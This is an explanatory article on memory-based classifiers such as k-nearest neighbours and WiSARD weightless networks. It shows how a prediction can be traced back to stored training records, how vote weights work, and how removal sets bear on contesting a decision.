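# Classifiers that predict from stored examples: tracing a prediction back to the training records behind it

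## What does it mean to classify from stored cases?

A classifier is a program that assigns an input to one of a fixed set of classes. For example, it might label an email "spam" or "not spam", or a chest X-ray "pneumonia" or "healthy". It learns from training examples, which are inputs whose class is already known. In most classifiers, training turns the examples into a set of numbers, such as the coefficients of a regression or the weights of a neural network, and the finished program no longer needs the examples.

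Some classifiers store their training examples. To classify a new input, they look up some of these examples and work out the class from their labels. The best-known method is k-nearest neighbours (k-NN). The tutorial *k-Nearest Neighbour Classifiers* (Cunningham and Delany, 2020) lists several names for the family: memory-based, example-based and case-based classification, and also "lazy" learning, because these classifiers do almost no work until there is an input to classify.

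This kind of classifier is useful to anyone who has to account for a prediction, because they can see which examples it used. A doctor who doubts a suggested diagnosis can look up the earlier cases it was based on and judge whether those patients resemble the current one.

### The nearest-neighbour rule

A stored record is a training example that the classifier keeps, together with its label. The memory is the set of all stored records, and the query is the new input. A k-NN classifier finds the k stored records closest to the query, called the query's neighbours, and takes a vote among their labels. In the simplest version, the most common label wins. The designer picks k, which is usually small and, when there are two classes, usually odd so that the vote cannot tie.

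Finding the closest stored records requires a way to measure distance. For data in a table, Cunningham and Delany give a basic distance, which is the sum of the differences between the query and a stored record on each feature. For a numerical feature, the difference is the gap between the two values, after rescaling to the range from 0 to 1. For a categorical feature, it is 0 if the values match and 1 if they do not. Each feature can also have its own weight.

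Other distance measures can pick other neighbours. The same tutorial gives the example of the points (1,1), (5,1) and (4,4). Adding up the differences between coordinates puts the second point 4 away from the first and the third point 6 away. Straight-line distance gives 4 and 4.24. Cubing the differences, adding them and taking the cube root gives 4 and 3.78, which makes the third point the nearer one. The records a k-NN classifier uses therefore depend on which distance measure somebody chose before the query arrived.

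Guidotti, Cinquini and colleagues (2025) give a medical example with synthetic data in *Towards the Formalization of a Trustworthy AI for Mining Interpretable Models*. The query is a patient with a lung capacity of 4.71 and an exhaled carbon monoxide level of 6.09. The five nearest stored patients are at distances 0.01, 0.02, 0.13, 0.14 and 0.20. The four closest are labelled "No Covid" and the fifth is labelled "Covid", so the classifier predicts "No Covid" by four votes to one. A reader who has the five patients' records can check every step of this prediction.

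### Vote weights, and an example with six records

Neighbours need not count equally. The general form of the prediction is a weighted sum over the n records in the memory:

$$\hat{y}(q) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i(q)\, y_i$$

Here q is the query and y_i is the label of record i, written as a list with a 1 in the position of its class and 0 everywhere else. The vote weight w_i(q) is the share of the prediction that record i's label contributes. The weights are never negative and add up to 1. The sum gives each class a total, and the classifier picks the class with the largest total.

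Methods differ in how they assign the weights. *Explaining the Success of Nearest Neighbor Methods in Prediction* (2025) describes them all as elections in which every training point votes for its own label. In k-NN, the k nearest points have equal weight and the others have none. In fixed-radius classification, every point within a set distance of the query has equal weight, however many there are. Kernel classification weights each point by a function of its distance from the query, typically one that shrinks as the distance grows.

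Six stored records are enough to show how much a prediction depends on the weights. Suppose they are at distances 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 from the query, with the labels A, B, A, B, B and A.

| Record | Distance | Label | Weight, k = 3, equal vote | Weight, k = 5, equal vote | Weight, k = 5, 1/distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | A | 0.333 | 0.200 | 0.438 |
| 2 | 2 | B | 0.333 | 0.200 | 0.219 |
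| 3 | 3 | A | 0.333 | 0.200 | 0.146 |
| 4 | 4 | B | 0 | 0.200 | 0.109 |
| 5 | 5 | B | 0 | 0.200 | 0.088 |
| 6 | 6 | A | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total for A | | | 0.667 | 0.400 | 0.584 |
| Total for B | | | 0.333 | 0.600 | 0.416 |
| Prediction | | | A | B | A |

The predicted class changes with k and the weighting, although the memory and the query stay the same. With k = 3 and an equal vote, A wins by two to one. With k = 5, records 4 and 5 also count, and B wins by three to two. The last column keeps the same five neighbours but weights each by one divided by its distance. The A records then total 1 + 1/3 = 1.33 and the B records 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/5 = 0.95, so A wins again. (Dividing each total by their sum, 2.28, gives the shares in the table.)

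Inverse-distance weighting is a common choice. Cunningham and Delany mention a variant that raises the distance to a power above 1, which further reduces the influence of remote neighbours. With squared distances, A's share in the example rises from 58% to 76%. Another variant makes the weight fall exponentially with distance. Inverse-distance weighting fails when a stored record is identical to the query, because it would have to divide by a distance of zero. *Curvature-Aware Radius Shrinkage for Adaptive Nearest Neighbor Classification* (2026) uses the usual fix of adding a small constant to every distance. An exact duplicate then gets a very large weight and will normally decide the vote by itself.

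The trace of a prediction is the list of stored records with a non-zero vote weight. In the example, the trace has three entries when k = 3 and five when k = 5, and record 6 appears in neither. With a kernel that never reaches zero, the trace is the entire memory. The weights matter as much as the names of the records. In the medical case above, the one "Covid" patient has a fifth of the vote when all votes are equal, but less than 3% when votes are weighted by inverse distance. The vote weight alone does not show whether deleting a given record would change the prediction, which takes a further calculation.

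### Addresses and prototypes

A classifier can find records in its memory by similarity or by exact address. A lookup table computes an address from the query and reads what training stored in the cell at that address. For the patient above, a crude scheme might drop the decimals from both measurements, which gives the address (4, 6). All five of the patient's neighbours happen to have the same address. But a stored patient with a lung capacity of 4.71 and a carbon monoxide level of 5.99 would have the address (4, 5), so the lookup would miss that record, even though its distance of 0.10 from the query is smaller than that of three of the five neighbours. Address lookup doesn't need to compute distances or search the memory, but it ignores every record outside the query's cell, and it gives no answer if that cell is empty unless the designer has provided a fallback.

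A stored record also differs from a prototype, which is a point that stands for many training examples. Salzberg (1991) describes instance-based learning as a model that keeps examples in memory as points and never changes them. A prototype may be a real training example that some procedure selected as typical, but it may also be an average that matches no real patient. In the survey *Interpretable Machine Learning*, Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021) give two reasons for using prototypes: comparing a query with every training example can be slow, and the nearest examples are not always good representatives of their class.

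### Encoders and embeddings

Adding up differences between features works tolerably well when each feature means something, as age or blood pressure does. It works badly for photographs, because shifting a picture sideways by a few pixels changes a large share of the pixel values even though the picture still shows the same bird. Modern systems therefore first pass inputs through an encoder, a neural network that turns each input into a list of numbers called its embedding. The classifier then measures distances between embeddings instead of raw inputs. Training adjusts the encoder so that inputs of the same class tend to have embeddings that are close together.

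The system computes the embeddings of the stored records once, in advance. To classify a query, it computes the query's embedding, finds the k nearest stored embeddings and takes a vote among their labels. It still shows the user each neighbor's original photograph and label.

Rudin and colleagues point out that learning an encoder is mathematically the same as learning a distance. If φ is the encoder, then straight-line distance between embeddings defines a distance between the raw inputs:

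$$d(x_1, x_2) = \lVert \varphi(x_1) - \varphi(x_2) \rVert$$

The choice that Cunningham and Delany's three points illustrate remains, but it is now encoded in a network's weights, where nobody can read it off. Two classifiers with the same memory and the same k can retrieve different records for the same query because their encoders differ.

### Where the idea comes from

Fix and Hodges (1951) proposed the rule in *Discriminatory Analysis*, a statistics report for the US Air Force School of Aviation Medicine. They wanted to decide which of two populations a new measurement came from, given a sample of each. The usual method assumed that both populations followed normal distributions with the same covariance, but statisticians often applied it to data that plainly did not. Fix and Hodges wanted a method that assumed almost nothing about the distributions. They suggested estimating how dense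 each population is around the new measurement by counting nearby sample points. Because a region of fixed size might contain hardly any points, they let the region grow until it held k points from the two samples combined, then compared how many came from each. They proved that as the samples grow, the method's decisions approach those of someone who knows both distributions exactly, provided that k also grows, but more slowly than the samples.

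A second report by Fix and Hodges (1952), also titled *Discriminatory Analysis*, looked at small samples and mostly at k = 1, the "rule of nearest neighbor". They thought this rule probably matched what people already do, and gave the example of a doctor whose diagnosis draws partly on the memory of an earlier patient with similar symptoms. They also calculated how much accuracy the rule loses when the older method's assumptions hold. For two normal populations with means two standard deviations apart, the nearest-neighbour rule errs about 22.5% of the time in the limit of large samples, against 15.9% for the older method. They warned that although the new procedures assume little about the data, the statistician has to judge how much each measurement should count in the distance, and a distance based on an uninformative measurement does no better than chance.

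Thomas Cover and Peter Hart proved the best-known guarantee in 1967: as the number of stored cases grows without limit, the error rate of the k = 1 rule is at most twice the lowest error rate any classifier could reach. In Fix and Hodges's case, the lowest possible rate is 15.9%, so their 22.5% is well within the bound of 31.8%.

Machine learning researchers took up the idea under the name instance-based learning. In *Instance-Based Learning Algorithms*, Aha, Kibler and Albert (1991) set out a framework for learners that work only from specific stored examples and take in new ones as they arrive. Storage was already a concern, and one of their algorithms kept fewer records. Its performance dropped quickly when the training data contained errors, so they added a statistical test to identify noisy records.

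Case-based reasoning developed separately, from work by Roger Schank and his students at Yale in the early 1980s on how people use remembered episodes. It goes beyond classification, aiming to solve a new problem by starting from the solution to an old one. In 1994, Agnar Aamodt and Enric Plaza gave it its standard description as a cycle of four steps. In a clinic, the system might first retrieve the records of earlier patients who resemble the new one. It then reuses their diagnosis, adapting it if necessary. A laboratory test confirms the diagnosis or leads the doctor to revise it. Finally, the system retains the new patient's record, with the confirmed or revised diagnosis, for future cases. A k-NN classifier carries out the first two steps, without any adapting. The last two steps let the memory improve with use, and they depend on someone finding out the right answer.

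### Interpretable by design, post hoc, faithful

Researchers often call stored-example classifiers interpretable by design, to distinguish them from models whose explanations are added after they are built. Rudin and colleagues illustrate the difference with three estate agents pricing a house. The first agent gives only a figure. The second says that the figure comes from the roof and the backyard, without explaining how. They compare this agent to a saliency map, which highlights the pixels that mattered to a neural network. The third agent presents comparable properties and shows how the comparison leads to the price. A k-NN classifier can give this third kind of explanation.

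An agent's explanation of a house price is worth having only if the agent really did price the house that way. Likewise, an explanation of a prediction is faithful if it reports what the classifier used to reach it. A post hoc explanation is produced after the prediction, by a method that took no part in making it. Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, write that post hoc methods approximate a model and may misreport how it reached a decision, whereas a model that is transparent by design provides an exact account of its own logic. Rudin and colleagues go further and argue that post hoc explanations are wrong or misleading too often for high-stakes use.

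A post hoc display and a faithful one can look identical on a screen. Suppose an ordinary neural network classifies an X-ray, and a separate program then displays the five most similar X-rays from the training set. The network did not retrieve those five images to make its prediction, so the display is post hoc. If a k-NN classifier displays its five neighbours and their vote weights, the display is faithful, because those votes alone determine the prediction. Leaving out some of the neighbours can make the display unfaithful. In the six-record example with k = 5 and an equal vote, the prediction is B, but a user who sees only the three nearest records sees two labelled A and one labelled B.

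How much more than this "interpretable" implies is open to dispute. Billa and colleagues class k-NN as interpretable under algorithmic transparency, which roughly means that a person can understand the procedure, but they do not list it with the models that a person could work through in full, such as a small decision tree. Guidotti and colleagues require the vote to be simple, such as a majority or an average, and the features used to measure similarity to make sense to a human or map back to something that does. With an encoder, the second condition may not hold. Rudin and colleagues are more lenient, noting that a person who cannot follow the whole path from image to embedding may still be able to see that the system has picked out a recognisable feature. On either view, tracing a prediction from a classifier with an encoder shows exactly how the records voted, but not why the encoder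 placed those records near the query.

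## What can be traced through a lookup table?

The simplest lookup table has one cell for every combination of feature values. Orange's *Lookup classifiers*, part of the documentation for a Python data-mining library, has an example with three features, a, b and e, which can take three, three and four values. The table therefore needs 3 × 3 × 4 = 36 cells. The program numbers each feature's values from 0 and computes the position of the cell:

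$$\text{index} = (a \times 3 + b) \times 4 + e$$

A record with a = 1, b = 2 and e = 3 goes to cell (1 × 3 + 2) × 4 + 3 = 23. Every one of the 36 cells contains at least one of the example's 556 records, so every possible query has an answer. A prediction traces back to the records in the query's cell, which all have the same vote weight. In a smaller table that uses only a and b, one cell holds 36 records of class 0 and 12 of class 1. For a query in that cell, the classifier predicts class 0 with 75% of the vote, and each of the 48 records has a weight of 1/48.

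Orange merges records with the same values into a single row with a count for each class, so the finished table no longer identifies the individual records. Anyone who kept the training file can recover them by filtering it for the row's values.

If the query's combination never occurred in training, Orange returns a missing value or passes the query to a second classifier. *Decision table for classifying point sources based on FIRST and 2MASS databases* (2007), an astronomy paper, describes a version that instead predicts the most common class in the whole table. That prediction traces back to every stored record rather than to a few exact matches. Other designs fill empty cells at random. *Learning and Memorization* (Chatterjee, 2018) gives an example with seven training records and eight cells, of which four are empty and one is tied. A coin toss decides all five, so no training record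 accounts for the outcome.

Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team located five layers of the language model Pythia 2.8B, about 50,000 neurons in all, that recall which sport each of 1,500 athletes plays, but could not fully explain how those layers do it. The team argued that a task of pure memorisation may allow no explanation except writing out the table. Knowing that LeBron James plays for the Los Angeles Lakers is little help in guessing Donovan Mitchell's team, so there is no general pattern for the intermediate steps to represent. Tracing a prediction through a plain lookup table has the same limit. The trace leads to the right records, but the only reason for the prediction is that those records matched.

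### Splitting the input into groups

Plain tables don't work for images. MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, has 60,000 training images of 28 by 28 pixels. Reduced to black and white, each image is a string of 784 bits. Susskind, Arora and colleagues (2022) point out in *Weightless Neural Networks for Efficient Edge Inference* that a table with a one-bit cell for every possible image would need 2^784 bits, about 1.7 × 10^156 times the number of atoms in the visible universe. A program could store only the cells that training fills, at most 60,000, but the table would still be useless for new images, because changing a single pixel changes the address, and the cell at the new address is almost certainly empty.

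The n-tuple classifier looks up pieces of the image instead. Bledsoe and Browning introduced it in 1959 to recognise printed characters with special table-lookup hardware, according to *Solving the Conjugacy Decision Problem via Machine Learning* (2017). The best-known version is WiSARD, short for Wilkie, Stonham and Aleksander's Recognition Device, which dates from 1981 and went on sale in 1984. Researchers call this family "weightless neural networks", since it uses tables where an ordinary network uses weights. WiSARD works as follows:

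1. The designer splits the input bits into groups of n, usually at random, and keeps the same groups for training and prediction.
2. Each class gets its own set of small tables, one per group. Each table has 2^n one-bit cells, and all of them start at 0.
3. For each training record, the program reads the bits of each group as an address and sets the cell at that address to 1. It does this only in the tables of the record's own class.
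4. For a query, the program reads the cells at the query's addresses in every class's tables and counts the 1s, or hits. The class with the most hits wins.

An MNIST image's 784 bits split into 49 groups of 16. Each table has 2^16 = 65,536 cells, so each class needs 49 × 65,536 = 3,211,264 cells. The tables for all ten digits take up about 32 million bits, or roughly 4 megabytes. Most cells stay empty because each digit has about 6,000 training images and each image sets one cell per table, so training can fill at most about 9% of them.

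This classifier can handle images it has never stored. *ULEEN* (Susskind, Arora and colleagues, 2023) explains that even if a new image matches no training image as a whole, many of its pieces will have occurred in one training image or another. How widely the classifier generalises depends on the group size. Small groups match easily, while large ones respond only to close copies, and a single group of all 784 bits would be the plain table again.

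### Which records produced the hits?

*AI from Concrete to Abstract* (Queiroz, Sampaio and colleagues, 2020) uses WiSARD to teach the general public, including children, how a machine learns. The paper's grid is small enough to work through by hand, with three columns (A to C) and five rows (1 to 5). Its 15 pixels form five groups of three.

The table below uses their grid and groups with three invented records. Record 1 is a letter E with three bars, each three pixels wide. Record 2 is an E with bars two pixels wide, and record 3 is a T. The query is an E with wide top and bottom bars and a narrow middle one. Black pixels are 1 and white pixels are 0.

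| Pixels in group | Query | Record 1 (E) | Record 2 (E) | Record 3 (T) | Hit for E | Hit for T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A4, B2, C1 | 101 | 101 | 100 | 011 | 1 | 0 |
| A1, C4, A5 | 101 | 101 | 101 | 100 | 1 | 0 |
| C3, A2, B4 | 010 | 110 | 010 | 001 | 1 | 0 |
| B3, C5, A3 | 111 | 111 | 101 | 100 | 1 | 0 |
| C2, B1, B5 | 011 | 011 | 011 | 011 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | | 4 matches | 3 matches | 1 match | 5 | 1 |

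E wins by five hits to one. Five is the highest possible score, the same as a stored record would get, but this query is not in the memory. Record 1 supplies the first and fourth hits, record 2 supplies the third, and the other two could have come from either record. A perfect score therefore doesn't show that the query matches a single stored record.

The finished classifier keeps only the cells, not the columns for the individual records. A 1 in a cell means that at least one E had that combination of pixels. Presenting the same pattern again has no effect because the cell is already set (Susskind et al., 2022). A cell that 2,000 training images share is therefore identical to one that a single image set by accident.

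Even with the record columns restored, there is no single correct way to divide the vote among records, because the weights in WiSARD belong to cells rather than to records, as they do in k-NN. Splitting each hit equally among the records behind it would give record 1 three of the five hits and record 2 the other two, but this split is a convention added afterwards, not part of the classifier.

### Storing record identifiers

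The obvious remedy is to store in each cell a list of the records that set it. This is practical for MNIST. Each of the 49 tables would store one 16-bit identifier for each of the 60,000 images. The identifiers would take up 60,000 × 49 × 16 ≈ 47 million bits, or about 5.9 megabytes, in addition to the 4 megabytes for the cells and any overhead for the lists.

That figure equals the size of the training set in black and white, since 49 × 16 = 784. A designer could therefore keep the images instead of the lists and recompute the addresses for each trace, which would take more time but lose no information.

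The harder problem is that a trace can be very long. The trace of an MNIST prediction would include every image of the winning digit that shares at least one hit with the query. That could be thousands of images, most of them matching the query in only a few groups. Ranking them by the number of shared groups would give a short list of similar images, much like a list of nearest neighbours. But the prediction doesn't use this ranking, and in the letter example the top-ranked record, record 1, accounts for only four of the five hits.

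### Counters

Another problem is that a large training set can leave most cells set to 1, so that all classes score about the same and ties become frequent (Duan, Sartori and colleagues, 2026, *TsetlinWiSARD*). The usual fix, bleaching, replaces each one-bit cell with a counter that goes up by one whenever a training record addresses it. At prediction, a cell produces a hit only if its count reaches a threshold. In the letter example, a threshold of 2 leaves E with two hits, from the cells that both E records address, and T with none.

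Counters also allow a record to be removed. *wisardpkg* (Lima Filho, Guarisa and colleagues, 2020) describes a software library with an "untrain" function that subtracts an example from the counters at its addresses. One-bit cells do not allow this. Suppose someone tries to delete record 1 from the letter classifier by resetting its five cells to 0. Two of those cells also belong to record 2, so E's score for the query drops to one hit, level with T. With counters, the shared cells go from 2 to 1 and E keeps three hits, as if training had never included record 1.

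A user can test whether a particular record influenced a prediction by untraining it and running the query again. However, the user needs the record, or at least its addresses, because they cannot be recovered from the counters. The user also cannot tell from the counters whether a given record was ever used in training.

Designs that save memory may lose the ability to subtract a training record's contribution. During training, the 2022 system by Susskind and colleagues compresses its counters with a Bloom filter, a structure in which several patterns can share the same storage. The ordinary counting version allows deletion, at the risk of later missing a pattern that is still there. Their version updates only the smallest of a pattern's counters, which reduces false matches but prevents deletion, a feature they did not need. After training, the system picks a threshold and turns every counter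 into a single bit, so the finished classifier has no counts left to subtract from.

### Mental images

DRASiW, an extension of WiSARD, uses the counters to draw a picture of what a class has stored. Its developers call this picture a "mental image". In the procedure Queiroz and colleagues describe, the program starts with a blank grid, goes through every cell in the class's tables, and adds the cell's count to each pixel that has a 1 in the cell's address. Pixels with higher totals appear darker.

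For the two E records, the pixels in column A and the middle pixels of the three bars each get a total of 2. The right-hand ends of the bars get 1, and the remaining pixels get 0. The result is an E with faded tips, which matches neither record.

In this basic form, the mental image is the average of the class's training images. Each pixel belongs to one group and each record adds 1 to one cell per group, so a pixel's total is the number of the class's training records in which it was black. The image therefore does not depend on how the designer grouped the pixels, and anyone with the training set could draw it without building the tables. It also leaves out the combinations of pixels within each group, which the classifier looks up. In the terms used here, it is a prototype, and no record can be read back from it.

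A single "mental image" of each class can still be useful. Queiroz and colleagues trained a classifier on six drawings of dog faces and six of flowers, and propose that learners compare new drawings with the two mental images and guess how the machine will classify them. *Producing pattern examples from "mental" images* (De Gregorio and colleagues, 2010) reports that mental images also improved WiSARD's classification of MNIST digits. But a user who wants to know why a particular drawing was classified as a flower gets the same picture as for every other drawing classified that way.

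### Chatterjee's networks of tables

In 2018 Satrajit Chatterjee asked how well a program could generalise if it could only memorise. He arranged lookup tables in layers. Each table in the first layer reads a few randomly chosen pixels, and each table in a later layer reads the outputs of a few randomly chosen tables in the layer before. For each combination of input values, a table counts the training examples in each of the two classes and outputs the class with the higher count. Every table is trained to predict the final label, one layer at a time, without gradient descent or search.

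His first network had five layers of 1,024 tables each and a final layer of one, and every table had eight inputs. The task was to separate the MNIST digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9. The network reached 89% accuracy on the training images and 87% on 10,000 test images, where guessing would get 50%. On the training images, individual tables averaged about 61% accuracy in the first layer and 88% in the fifth.

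Chatterjee then varied the number of inputs per table. He also repeated the training with randomly shuffled labels, which left nothing to learn except the individual images.

| Inputs per table | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Training accuracy, shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.51 |
| 8 | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.60 |
| 12 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| 14 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.92 |
| 16 | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.98 |

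With 12 inputs, the network could memorise most of the shuffled labels, and it still got 90% of the test images right when trained on the real labels. So a program that only memorises can generalise to some extent. Beyond 12 inputs, the training score reached 100% and the test score fell.

k-NN did better on this task, with 97%, although it took more than an hour to evaluate where the tables took seconds. On a harder task, with colour photographs from the CIFAR-10 collection, the tables and k-NN tied at 63%, and a convolutional neural network reached 71%. On these results, somebody who wanted traceable predictions would have had little reason to choose the tables except speed.

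The layers make tracing harder than in WiSARD. In a sense the prediction can still be traced exactly, because the final table outputs the majority class of the training records in one of its cells. With eight inputs, that table has 256 cells for 60,000 records, an average of 234 per cell. The cells used for most predictions probably hold far more, since Chatterjee found that tables in deeper layers increasingly agree in their outputs, which pushes most records into a few cells.

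Those records don't have to look like the query. They share a cell with it because eight tables in the fifth layer gave the same outputs for all of them. Those outputs depend on the earlier layers, which depend on counts from the whole training set. The earlier layers act much like an encoder. Untraining a record also takes more than subtracting its counts, because removing it could flip the output of a first-layer table and change the addresses of other records in later layers. Those layers would then need to be counted again.

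### Tables trained by error correction

More recent designs no longer simply write entries into their tables. In the 2023 system by Susskind and colleagues, each cell holds a real number during training, which gradient descent adjusts over many passes through the data. The program then rounds each number to a single bit. Together with other changes, such as combining several small models, this training method raised the best reported MNIST accuracy for weightless networks from 91.5% to 98.46%.

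The 2026 system by Duan and colleagues keeps WiSARD's structure but changes its cells only when it misclassifies an example. If it mistakes a 4 for a 9, it moves the addressed cells in the tables for 4 towards 1 and those in the tables for 9 towards 0, each with a certain probability. The system was more accurate than both standard WiSARD and bleaching on all six datasets they tested.

The contents of a cell then have no simple relation to the training records. A record that the classifier always gets right never changes a cell, even if the record matches the query perfectly. A cell may hold 0 because of a record of another class. Each cell also starts at random just above or just below the midpoint between 0 and 1, so a cell that no record ever changed can still produce a hit. To explain a cell's value, one would need a log of every correction during training, including the random draws,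 and not just a list of the records that address the cell.

Work from 2025 and 2026 that calls table-like classifiers interpretable generally means that a reader can follow their rules. A table with two one-bit inputs is a logic gate. It has four cells, and filling them in gives one of 16 functions, such as AND or OR. *Learning Interpretable Differentiable Logic Networks for Time-Series Classification* (2025) trains networks of such gates by gradient descent, then extracts the logical rules and simplifies them with algebra software. *Knowledge Distillation from Neural Networks to Differentiable Logic Networks* (2026) likewise describes the decisions of trained logic networks as directly interpretable. A reader can check which combinations of inputs lead to which class, but the rules do not identify the training records that produced them.

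Rules become harder to read as their number grows. Mommen, Keuninckx and colleagues (2026), in *Logic Gate Networks and Lookup Table Networks as Lightweight Hardware Classifiers*, classify heartbeats from electrocardiograms with both kinds of network, using 8,000 gates per layer in the logic version. They favor these networks because they use little energy. The table classifier itself uses 0.46 nanojoules per heartbeat, which would suit a pacemaker whose battery is hard to replace. The best models reach 94.4% accuracy on patients not in the training data, but about 89% of the test heartbeats are normal, so a program that always answered "normal" would be about 89% accurate. A cardiologist who questioned one of these classifications could in principle follow it gate by gate, but could not look up the training heartbeats it was based on.

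## Which stored records decided a nearest-neighbour prediction?

In a k-NN classifier, each vote belongs to one stored record, whereas tracing a WiSARD prediction requires inventing a way to divide hits among records. But people who ask which records "decided" a k-NN prediction may want to know which records the classifier used, which ones would change the result if deleted, or how much each one is worth. The records can differ from one question to the next, even in the six-record example, where the labels from nearest to farthest are A, B, A, B, B and A. With k = 3 and an equal vote, the classifier predicts A by two votes to one.

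### Vote weights

Records 1, 2 and 3 each have a vote weight of 1/3, and the other three have none. In *Obtaining Example-Based Explanations from Deep Neural Networks*, Dong, Boström and colleagues (2025) call this kind of answer an example attribution.

Vote weights show what the classifier used. Anyone can read them off the trace without rerunning the classifier or knowing the right answer. They need to be read together with the labels, since record 2 has the same weight as record 1 but voted for B. They cannot show the effect of deleting a record, because they contain no information about the next nearest record, which would vote in its place.

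### Deleting one record

If record 1 is deleted, the three nearest records are 2, 3 and 4, with the labels B, A and B, and the prediction changes from A to B. Deleting record 3 has the same effect. Deleting record 2 leaves the prediction at A, because record 4 replaces it and also has the label B. Deleting record 4, 5 or 6 doesn't change the prediction, because none of them is among the three nearest.

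This test takes little computation. *Exact and Certified Data Shapley for Weighted Nearest Neighbor Regression* (Lyu and Peng, 2026) includes a lemma showing that a record can affect the prediction only if fewer than k of the other records are nearer to the query. Only the k nearest records therefore need to be tested, and whichever one is removed, the record in place k + 1 replaces it.

With two classes, an odd k and equally weighted votes, deleting a single record changes the prediction only if the winning class leads by one vote and the next-nearest record, in place k + 1, has the losing label. Deleting any neighbour on the winning side then changes the result, so the test never shows that one of them is more important than the others. In the Covid example, the vote was four to one, so no single deletion could have changed the prediction; the closest possible result was three to two.

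Single deletion is useful for checking whether a known problem with one record, such as a corrupted measurement, affected the result. It is a poor general measure of importance because it can miss a record's importance when other records resemble it. *Efficient Banzhaf-Based Data Valuation for k-Nearest Neighbors Classification* (Zhang, Oettershagen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a small two-dimensional dataset. Only three training points changed the result when deleted alone, and none did once every point had a copy.

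### Removal sets

Suppose record 4 had the label A instead of B, so that the labels are A, B, A, A, B and A. The three voters and the prediction stay the same, but now no single deletion changes the result, because record 4 replaces any deleted voter and adds a vote for A. Records 1 and 3 together form a removal set, because deleting both leaves records 2, 4 and 5 as the voters, and B wins by two to one.

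Two of the three smallest removal sets are records 1 and 4, and records 3 and 4. Record 4 is in both, although it had no vote in the original prediction and does not appear in its trace. *Finding Most Influential Sets* (2026) describes the same difficulty for statistical models in general. Some data points reinforce each other and others mask each other's effects, so testing them one by one can miss their combined effect.

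When there are two classes, k is odd and every vote counts equally, the smallest removal set has r − k records. The losing class needs (k + 1)/2 votes to win, and r is the place, in order of distance, of the record that would supply the last of those votes. Moving that record up to place k takes r − k deletions of records ahead of it. With the original labels, the second-nearest B is record 4, so the smallest set has 4 − 3 = 1 record. After the relabelling, the second-nearest B is record 5, so the smallest set has two.

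### A removal experiment

Su, Li and Lease (2024), in *Wrapper Boxes*, tested how well removal sets can be found in practice. They used two collections of text:

- ToxiGen contains statements generated by the language model GPT-3, which people rated as toxic or benign. The researchers used 6,980 for training and 940 for testing.
- e-SNLI contains pairs of sentences. The classifier has to decide whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. There were 549,361 training pairs and 9,824 test pairs.

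An encoder based on the language model DeBERTa supplied the embeddings, and a k-NN classifier with k = 5 and an equal vote made the predictions, about as accurately as DeBERTa itself. The search for a removal set was greedy, meaning that it took the nearest suitable record at each step and never reconsidered:

1. Sort the stored records by distance from the query.
2. Mark those whose label matches the prediction as candidates.
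3. Delete the nearest candidate and take a new vote among the five nearest remaining records.
4. Repeat until the predicted class changes. The deleted records are the removal set.

The search took less than a second per query, since k-NN needs no retraining after a deletion. Su and colleagues caution that none of the methods they discuss guarantees the smallest set, or a unique one. The relabelled example shows that the sets are not unique, but when all votes count equally, this search does find a smallest set. After j deletions, the k voting records must come from the k + j records that were nearest at the start. Deleting j records of the predicted class from that group leaves that class with as few votes as possible and the other classes with as many as possible. If that doesn't change the prediction, no other choice of j records will.

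For comparison, the researchers ran two methods from *How Many and Which Training Points Would Need to be Removed* (Yang, Jain and Wallace, 2023). Both work on logistic regression, which learns a coefficient for each number in the embedding and does not consult stored records. They use influence functions, which estimate how the coefficients would shift if certain records were left out of training. The fast method adds up the estimated effects, while the slow one starts with the whole training set and repeatedly shrinks it.

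Su and colleagues also applied their greedy search to a decision tree and to a classifier that groups the training records into two or three clusters and gives a query the label of the nearest cluster. They counted a set of training records as verified only if the prediction changed when they deleted the set and, where necessary, refitted the classifier.

| Classifier and search | ToxiGen: inputs with a verified set | ToxiGen: median size | e-SNLI: inputs with a verified set | e-SNLI: median size |
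|---|---|---|---|---|
| k-NN, greedy | 100% | 211 | 100% | 77.5 |
| Logistic regression, fast influence | 27.13% | 51 | 0.39% | 76,446.5 |
| Logistic regression, slow influence | 26.49% | 33 | 0.11% | 2 |
| Decision tree, greedy | 12.02% | 24 | 3.23% | 89 |
| Clusters, greedy | 100% | 6,377 | 100% | 140,523 |

The perfect score for k-NN was guaranteed because the search could delete every record of the predicted class, and a k-NN classifier cannot predict a class that has no records left. The decision tree did badly because the search could delete only records in the query's leaf, the group of training records that the tree treats alike.

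The influence methods were also applied to a harder task than they were built for. Yang, Jain and Wallace considered only two classes, and e-SNLI has three. The fast method proposed a set for about 90% of the e-SNLI inputs, but almost none of those sets worked. On ToxiGen, Su and colleagues suspect the problem was the three-to-one imbalance between benign and toxic statements. When they reran the fast method on the five two-class datasets from the original work, it produced verified sets for 7% to 90% of inputs.

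The median sizes are hard to compare across rows because each median covers only the inputs for which that method succeeded. For example, the fast influence method's median of 51 on ToxiGen excludes the nearly three quarters of inputs for which it failed.

### Contesting a decision

On ToxiGen, the median removal set for k-NN contains 211 records, or 3% of the memory. By the formula above, a removal set of that size means that the third-nearest record of the opposite class is the 216th nearest record overall (211 + 5). The 216 nearest records therefore include three of the opposite class and 213 with the predicted label.

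Suppose a website blocks somebody's post as toxic and shows the five stored statements that voted. The author persuades the website that one of them should never have been in the memory, and the website deletes it. The sixth-nearest statement takes its place, probably also with the label "toxic", and the post stays blocked. In a neighbourhood like the median one, the author would have to discredit 211 statements to change the result. (The median covers both kinds of prediction. Sets for toxic predictions may be smaller, as the memory holds fewer toxic statements.)

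Su and colleagues note that a large removal set is harder to audit but can also be a sign of a robust prediction. A website could reasonably tell the author that hundreds of similar statements support its decision, but that defence depends on the labels being correct. If the same careless annotator labelled all 211 statements, the size of the set shows how far the annotator's mistakes have spread. The author would then do better to ask for a new vote without any of that annotator's records than to dispute them one at a time.

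Correcting labels can be far more effective than deleting records. A relabelled neighbour still counts in the vote, but for the other class, so with two classes and k = 5, relabelling three neighbours is always enough to change the prediction. An author who can show that three of the five displayed statements are really benign can therefore get the prediction changed, even if it would have taken 211 deletions. Su and colleagues mention relabelling as an alternative to removal, but say it is still unclear how well it works with more than two classes.

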